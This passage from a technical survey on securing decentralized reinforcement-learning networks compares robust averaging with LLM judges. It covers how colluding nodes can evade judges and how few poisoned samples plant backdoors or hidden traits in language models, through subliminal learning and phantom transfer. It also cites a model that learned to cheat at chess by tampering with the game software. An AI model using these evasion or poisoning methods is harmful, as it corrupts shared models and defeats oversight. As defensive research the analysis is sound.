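Several systems from 2025 and 2026 adapt these ideas. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes another open reinforcement-learning network, in which validators use a four-byte summary of each token's 32 largest activations, about half the size of a TOPLOC commitment. *EigenAI* (2026) makes results exactly reproducible on fixed types of GPU and allows a period in which anyone may challenge them. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes software that makes a model's output reproducible across supported hardware and issues a receipt recording the model, prompt, settings and text.

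Random checks must also be unpredictable to the nodes being checked. In *VeriLLM* (2025), all nodes publish commitments to their activations before the system uses those commitments to derive the positions to check. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that a node may try many commitments until it finds one that leads to a check it would pass, unless the randomness comes from an outside source.

*Seal, Then Sample* uses cryptographic proofs, which a validator can check without holding the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a single run took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent on a whole-number version of the model's calculation. Checking took 46 seconds. To save time, the node proved only five of the calculation's 163 parts, chosen at random. This would detect fraud about 97% of the time if half the parts were false, but only 3% of the time if one were.

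Some chips can instead certify which program they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of over 100 specialists, notes that this requires trust in the chip's maker and gives limited protection against someone with physical access. In an open network, every node's owner has that access. The summary lists verifying training, as opposed to text generation, as a direction for future research.

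Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have since made progress on checking training with a system that records a fingerprint of the model and data at every step and replays some steps at random. It added at most 19% to the training time of a model with 2 billion parameters. If it replayed 1% of steps, it would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 300 false updates, but a 99% chance of missing a single one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one malicious update to plant a backdoor. The fast version of the system also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate.

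### Genuine work can still do harm

Even a perfect check shows only that the agreed program produced the result from the agreed inputs. DRACO or Verde would accept a correct gradient computed on mislabelled data, even though it is harmful. Similarly, if the shared model has learned to write an attacker's phrase, a completion containing that phrase is still genuine output. Checking whether a contribution is useful requires a separate test, such as Gauntlet's measurement of a pseudo-gradient's effect on the loss.

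Recomputation also limits who can contribute. A validator cannot recompute a person's solution, and it can recompute another model's answer only if it has that model and knows its settings. INTELLECT-2 could use these checks because every node ran the same weights. The checks are impractical, as is the likelihood check, in a mixed-model network such as SAPO's, where each model also changes after every round of training.

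## How robust averaging and text filtering compare when attackers collude

A robust aggregation rule assesses each gradient by its distance from the others, so it fails once malicious nodes outnumber honest ones. In text filtering, a language model called a judge accepts or rejects each completion separately. If an honest node runs its own judge, other nodes cannot outvote it, however many collude, and can only try to submit bad text that it will accept.

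| | Robust averaging | Each node runs its own judge | Nodes vote on completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defence examines | Distances between gradients | The text of one completion | The text of one completion, then the count of verdicts |
| What a node has to trust | An honest majority and a correct limit for f | The judge and the reference answers | The judge, the reference answers and most of the voters |
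| What theory guarantees | A maximum distance from the honest average | Nothing, though researchers have measured error rates | A reliable result only if most voters are honest and usually right |
| Computation | From about as much as a plain average to n times as much | About 28 times as much as writing the node's own completions | Less per node if only some nodes judge each completion |
| What more colluders gain | A larger error, then full control at one half | More chances to get text accepted | Control of the verdicts |

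The figure of 28 is the earlier estimate for four nodes that train 1.5-billion-parameter models and use a 14-billion-parameter judge.

### A ceiling for gradients and an error rate for text

The main theorems on robust averaging allow for collusion, but they require an honest majority. Bareilles and colleagues note that even with an honest majority, no rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest gradients.

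If a quarter of the nodes are malicious, that factor is 0.5. For any rule the server uses, some set of gradients will shift the result by at least 0.7 standard deviations of the honest gradients. This minimum rises to 1.4 when 40% of the nodes are malicious and almost 5 at 49%. When honest nodes hold different data, some of this error, called the heterogeneity floor, remains no matter how long training lasts.

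A local judge does not require attackers to make up less than half of the nodes, so its protection depends on its error rate. The 14-billion-parameter judge that Blagoev and colleagues used accepted 3.75% of completions containing "All hail to the thief" and 74.75% of honest reference solutions. To illustrate, these rates can be applied to one of their batches of 384 completions, 12 for each of 32 prompts.

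- If 25% are poisoned, the judge accepts about 4 of the 96 poisoned completions and 215 of the 288 honest ones. Poison makes up 1.6% of what it accepts.
- If 75% are poisoned, it accepts about 11 of the 288 poisoned completions and 72 of the 96 honest ones, so the poisoned share is 13%.

No averaging rule could offer any guarantee in the second case, but the judge accepts honest text at about 20 times the rate of poisoned text, so honest completions still outnumber poisoned ones by more than six to one among those accepted. Poisoned completions would have to make up 95% of the batch to make up half of those accepted.

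The illustration favours the judge because it assumes every honest completion is as good as a reference solution. Early in training, most honest completions are wrong and receive no reward. If one in five honest completions is correct, the second case leaves 11 poisoned completions and 14 correct honest ones.

The error rate also depends heavily on the judge. Blagoev and colleagues tried three sizes, all with written reasoning before the decision.

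| Judge's parameters (billions) | False arithmetic accepted (%) | Inserted phrase accepted (%) | Honest solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.4 | 38 | 83.2 |
| 14 | 1.54 | 3.75 | 74.75 |
| 32 | 1.23 | 37 | 96 |

The largest judge was best at recognising both false and honest arithmetic, but it accepted the phrase ten times as often as the mid-sized judge did. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. With the largest judge, the poisoned share of accepted completions would be 11% for false arithmetic and 54% for the phrase. A network that chose its judge by testing it on false arithmetic would therefore have picked one that was poor at rejecting the phrase.

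### When colluders share a text that passes

These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, so that each poisoned completion has a 3.75% chance of being accepted. Colluders, however, could choose completions that the judge is more likely to accept. Blagoev and colleagues had the judge read 100 completions containing the phrase four times each, so 3.75% means 15 acceptances in 400 verdicts. Those could have come from 15 completions accepted once each, or from a few that the judge accepted nearly every time.

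If some texts pass nearly every time, one colluder can find them and share them with the rest. The judge in these experiments is a publicly available model, so attackers could run it themselves and test drafts before sending any. At a 3.75% acceptance rate, they would need about 27 drafts on average to get one accepted, and more to find a text that passes reliably. Each text answers only one question, so they would need a new one for each prompt. If the prompts come from a public dataset, they could prepare the texts in advance.

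Suppose the attackers get all 96 poisoned completions in the first case past the judge. The accepted completions are then 96 poisoned and 215 honest, so 31% are poisoned, compared with 25% without the judge. The judge raises the poisoned share because it now rejects only honest completions.

| Malicious share (%) | Lowest error any averaging rule can guarantee (honest standard deviations) | Poisoned share of accepted text, independent errors (%) | Poisoned share of accepted text, all poison passes (%) |
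|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 13 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 31 |
| 40 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 49 | 4.95 | 4.6 | 56 |
| 75 | No limit | 13 | 80 |

Gradient error and the share of poisoned text are different quantities, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. The second column assumes the attackers use their best possible plan, but the third does not. A single discovery by one colluder could make the fourth column apply to a network instead of the third.

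The likelihood check used in same-model networks has the same weakness, except that chance plays no part. Every node holds the same weights, so a text that passes at one node passes at all of them.

Discarding duplicate completions would help only a little. Suppose a group contains nine wrong honest completions and three copies of one poisoned text. Each copy has an advantage of 1.73, and together they have a weight of 0.43 in the GRPO update. If the node keeps only one copy, its advantage rises to 3 and its weight is 0.30, so discarding the other two reduces the poisoned text's total weight by less than a third. The colluders could also reword each copy to avoid being caught as duplicates.

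Using several different judges looks more promising. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges differed tenfold in how often they missed the phrase, so a text that gets past one may not get past another. But Blagoev and colleagues tested each judge separately, so their results don't show how often a text that gets past one also gets past the others. If two judges miss the same texts, using both would add computation but little protection.

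### One survivor among twelve

Even when the judge's errors are independent, the poisoned completions it misses can have more influence than their number suggests. If one poisoned completion in a group of 12 gets a reward of 1 and the other 11 get 0, its advantage is √11, or about 3.3. A single extreme value has little effect on a median.

In the first case, we can calculate the size of this effect for groups in which every honest completion is wrong. Without a judge, three poisoned completions per group push the model towards the phrase with a weight of 0.43. With the judge, at least one poisoned completion survives in about one group in nine. When only one survives, the two rejected completions push slightly against the phrase, leaving a net weight of 0.23. Averaged over all groups, the push falls to about 6% of its original strength, a smaller reduction than the 3.75% survival rate of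 poisoned completions would suggest. The judge is still well worth having. If three of the other 11 completions are also right, the survivor's advantage drops to 1.4.

### Voting on completions brings the majority back

Running a judge on every completion takes a lot of compute, so nodes might share the work and vote. Voting also improves accuracy if all the voters are honest and their errors are independent. With three voters, a poisoned completion passes only if at least two of them are wrong, so its chance of passing falls from 3.75% to 0.4%. The chance that an honest solution passes rises from 75% to 84%.

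Malicious nodes can vote too. Suppose they make up a quarter of a large network, accept every poisoned completion and reject every honest one. The table shows the result when the network picks three voters at random for each completion.

| Who decides | Poisoned completions accepted (%) | Honest solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One honest node's judge | 3.75 | 74.75 |
| Three honest voters | 0.4 | 84 |
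| Three voters, each with a 25% chance of being malicious | 19 | 59 |

In the batch of 384, such a vote would accept about 18 poisoned completions and 170 honest ones. About 10% of the accepted completions would be poisoned, six times the share with a local judge.

A larger vote is more reliable as long as the honest side keeps its majority, but honest voters' mistakes reduce the share of malicious nodes it can tolerate. If every node in a very large network votes, honest solutions begin to fail once a third of the nodes are malicious, because the other two-thirds approve them only 74.75% of the time, which gives just under half of all votes. Poisoned completions begin to pass once 48% of the nodes are malicious. Wherever joining is free, one owner could reach these shares cheaply with Sybil identities.

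Instead of voting on a verdict, nodes could treat it as a calculation that others can repeat. If the judge and its random numbers were fixed and the arithmetic were reproducible, Verde's referee could settle any disagreement as long as at least one of the nodes running the judge was honest. This would prove which verdict the judge produced, but not that the verdict was correct.

### Harm that no reader of the text would see

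A perfect judge of text would still miss subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment is simpler than the one with mathematics solutions:

1. Instruct a model (the teacher) to love a particular animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
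3. Train a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite.

Nodes that update all their parameters are harder to influence through subliminal learning, but they are not immune. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect vanished in students trained this way, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that it occurs when they have enough data. Students trained on lists from a cat-loving teacher, with the best step size chosen for each method. With 25,800 lists, a student that updated all its parameters named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one that trained the smallest possible set of added parameters. With 500,000 different lists, full training also transferred the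 preference strongly. Students that added larger sets of parameters did not catch up by repeating 10,000 lists 40 times, so new examples matter more than extra training.

The same experiments are evidence against using a penalty to keep a model near its starting point, because several kinds of penalty made the hidden preference stronger. Feng and colleagues suggest that the penalties favour simple changes to the model, and that a preference for cats is a simple change. They did not test GRPO's own penalty, which had given minimal protection against the inserted phrase in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments.

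An attacker would want to transfer something more useful than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that the standard procedure had a meaningful effect in only one of the four models tested, and failed for a whole statement such as "AI is superior to humans". *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends mainly on a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. This explanation fits simple traits best.

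Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues nevertheless transferred more complex behaviours in *Beyond Owls* (2026). In one experiment, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. In another, it cheated at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software.

| Behaviour | What the student trained on | Comparison (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3, before training | 59.8 |
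| Cheats at chess | 100,000 number lists, with the teacher's probabilities | 10.9, before training | 58.3 |
| Replies in French to a woman's name | 90,000 number lists, with the teacher's probabilities | 0, for other prompts | 23.5 |
| Replies in French to a woman's name | 4.5 million number lists, text only | 0, for other prompts | 17.0 at its peak |

In the two middle rows, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible tokens, which carry far more information than the chosen token alone. Networks such as SAPO send only text, so the first and last rows are closer to how they work. In the last row, the student first replied in French after about 3.4 million examples.

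A malicious node in the *Hail to the Thief* experiments sends 96 completions per round, so it would need about 270 rounds to send 25,800 examples and over 35,000 to send 3.4 million. Twenty colluding nodes could send them in a twentieth of the time. These comparisons are rough. A mathematics solution is longer than a list of ten numbers and may carry more of the hidden signal, but the students in the hidden-trait experiments imitated every example they saw and had no other data, unlike the nodes in a GRPO network. Those experiments did not use GRPO, so it is still unknown whether a hidden trait would spread through shared completions.

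The trait may also stay hidden after training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, one student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the same general instructions as in training, and in 13% when given none. A tester whose instructions differed from the network's could miss most of the effect.

### Whether different models are safer

Mixing model families gives a network some protection. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from another family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and the model counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a similar model trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

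A related attack does cross between model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma model with a hidden preference write short answers to ordinary instructions, then removed every answer that mentioned the subject of that preference. Models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference when trained on the rest. A judge given a full description of the attack and its target flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about as many as a filter might flag in clean data. GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining answers still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers about favourites, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

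Feng and colleagues report that later work traced this transfer to faint cues in the wording. A better judge might therefore detect them, though it would probably have to compare many completions at once. A judge that reads each completion separately cannot make that comparison, although reading them separately is what protects it from being outvoted.

This attack should be harder to carry out through school mathematics, because arithmetic leaves a model little choice of wording. Draganov and colleagues found that training on 5,000 answers to very open questions, such as requests for stories, made the student name the target over 50% of the time. With moderately open questions, the rate stayed below 20%. In their main tests, every training example came from the biased model, and they did not try reinforcement learning.

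### When the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Robust averaging treats an attacker's strength as a share of the network, so adding honest nodes dilutes it. Dilution may not work against hidden triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

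Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack's success. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the learned response.

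*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 training runs meant to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that uses software tools. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it often worked with about 1,000 or more.

If such counts applied to shared completions, a filter with a steady error rate would only delay the attack. In the illustration with 25% poison, the judge accepts 3.6 poisoned completions per round, so it would let through 250 in about 70 rounds and 1,000 in about 280. With 75% poison, 250 would get through in 23 rounds. More colluders would speed up the attack, but even a small group would succeed if training lasted long enough.

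The counts may well not carry over directly. These models were all trained to imitate the poisoned text, whereas GRPO weights text by its advantage. Souly and colleagues also found that an attacker needs more examples when many of them fall in the same training batch, as they would in a small network.

The success of other attacks does depend on the malicious share. Draganov and colleagues got equally strong effects from 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 and 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Their attack changes a general preference, which all the clean text probably counteracts. Blagoev and colleagues saw both patterns. With horizontal sharing, where honest completions compete in every group, the inserted phrase stopped spreading when the malicious share was very low. With vertical sharing, where the attacker fills whole groups, the false arithmetic attack remained almost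 as successful as the malicious share fell.

Later clean training does not reliably remove a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues saw their triggers weaken slowly under further clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch, so that a trigger would make them run an attacker's command. They then put the models through three stages of clean training, ending with GRPO. With 32 attempts per prompt, the attack succeeded at least once on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 93% for one with 4 billion. A network whose nodes all start from the same downloaded model could therefore inherit a backdoor before anyone shares a completion.

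The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs varies greatly with the behaviour they want from the model. Souly and colleagues needed 250 to produce gibberish. With a rarer kind of trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts after 2,500 poisoned documents and on 20% after 500,000.
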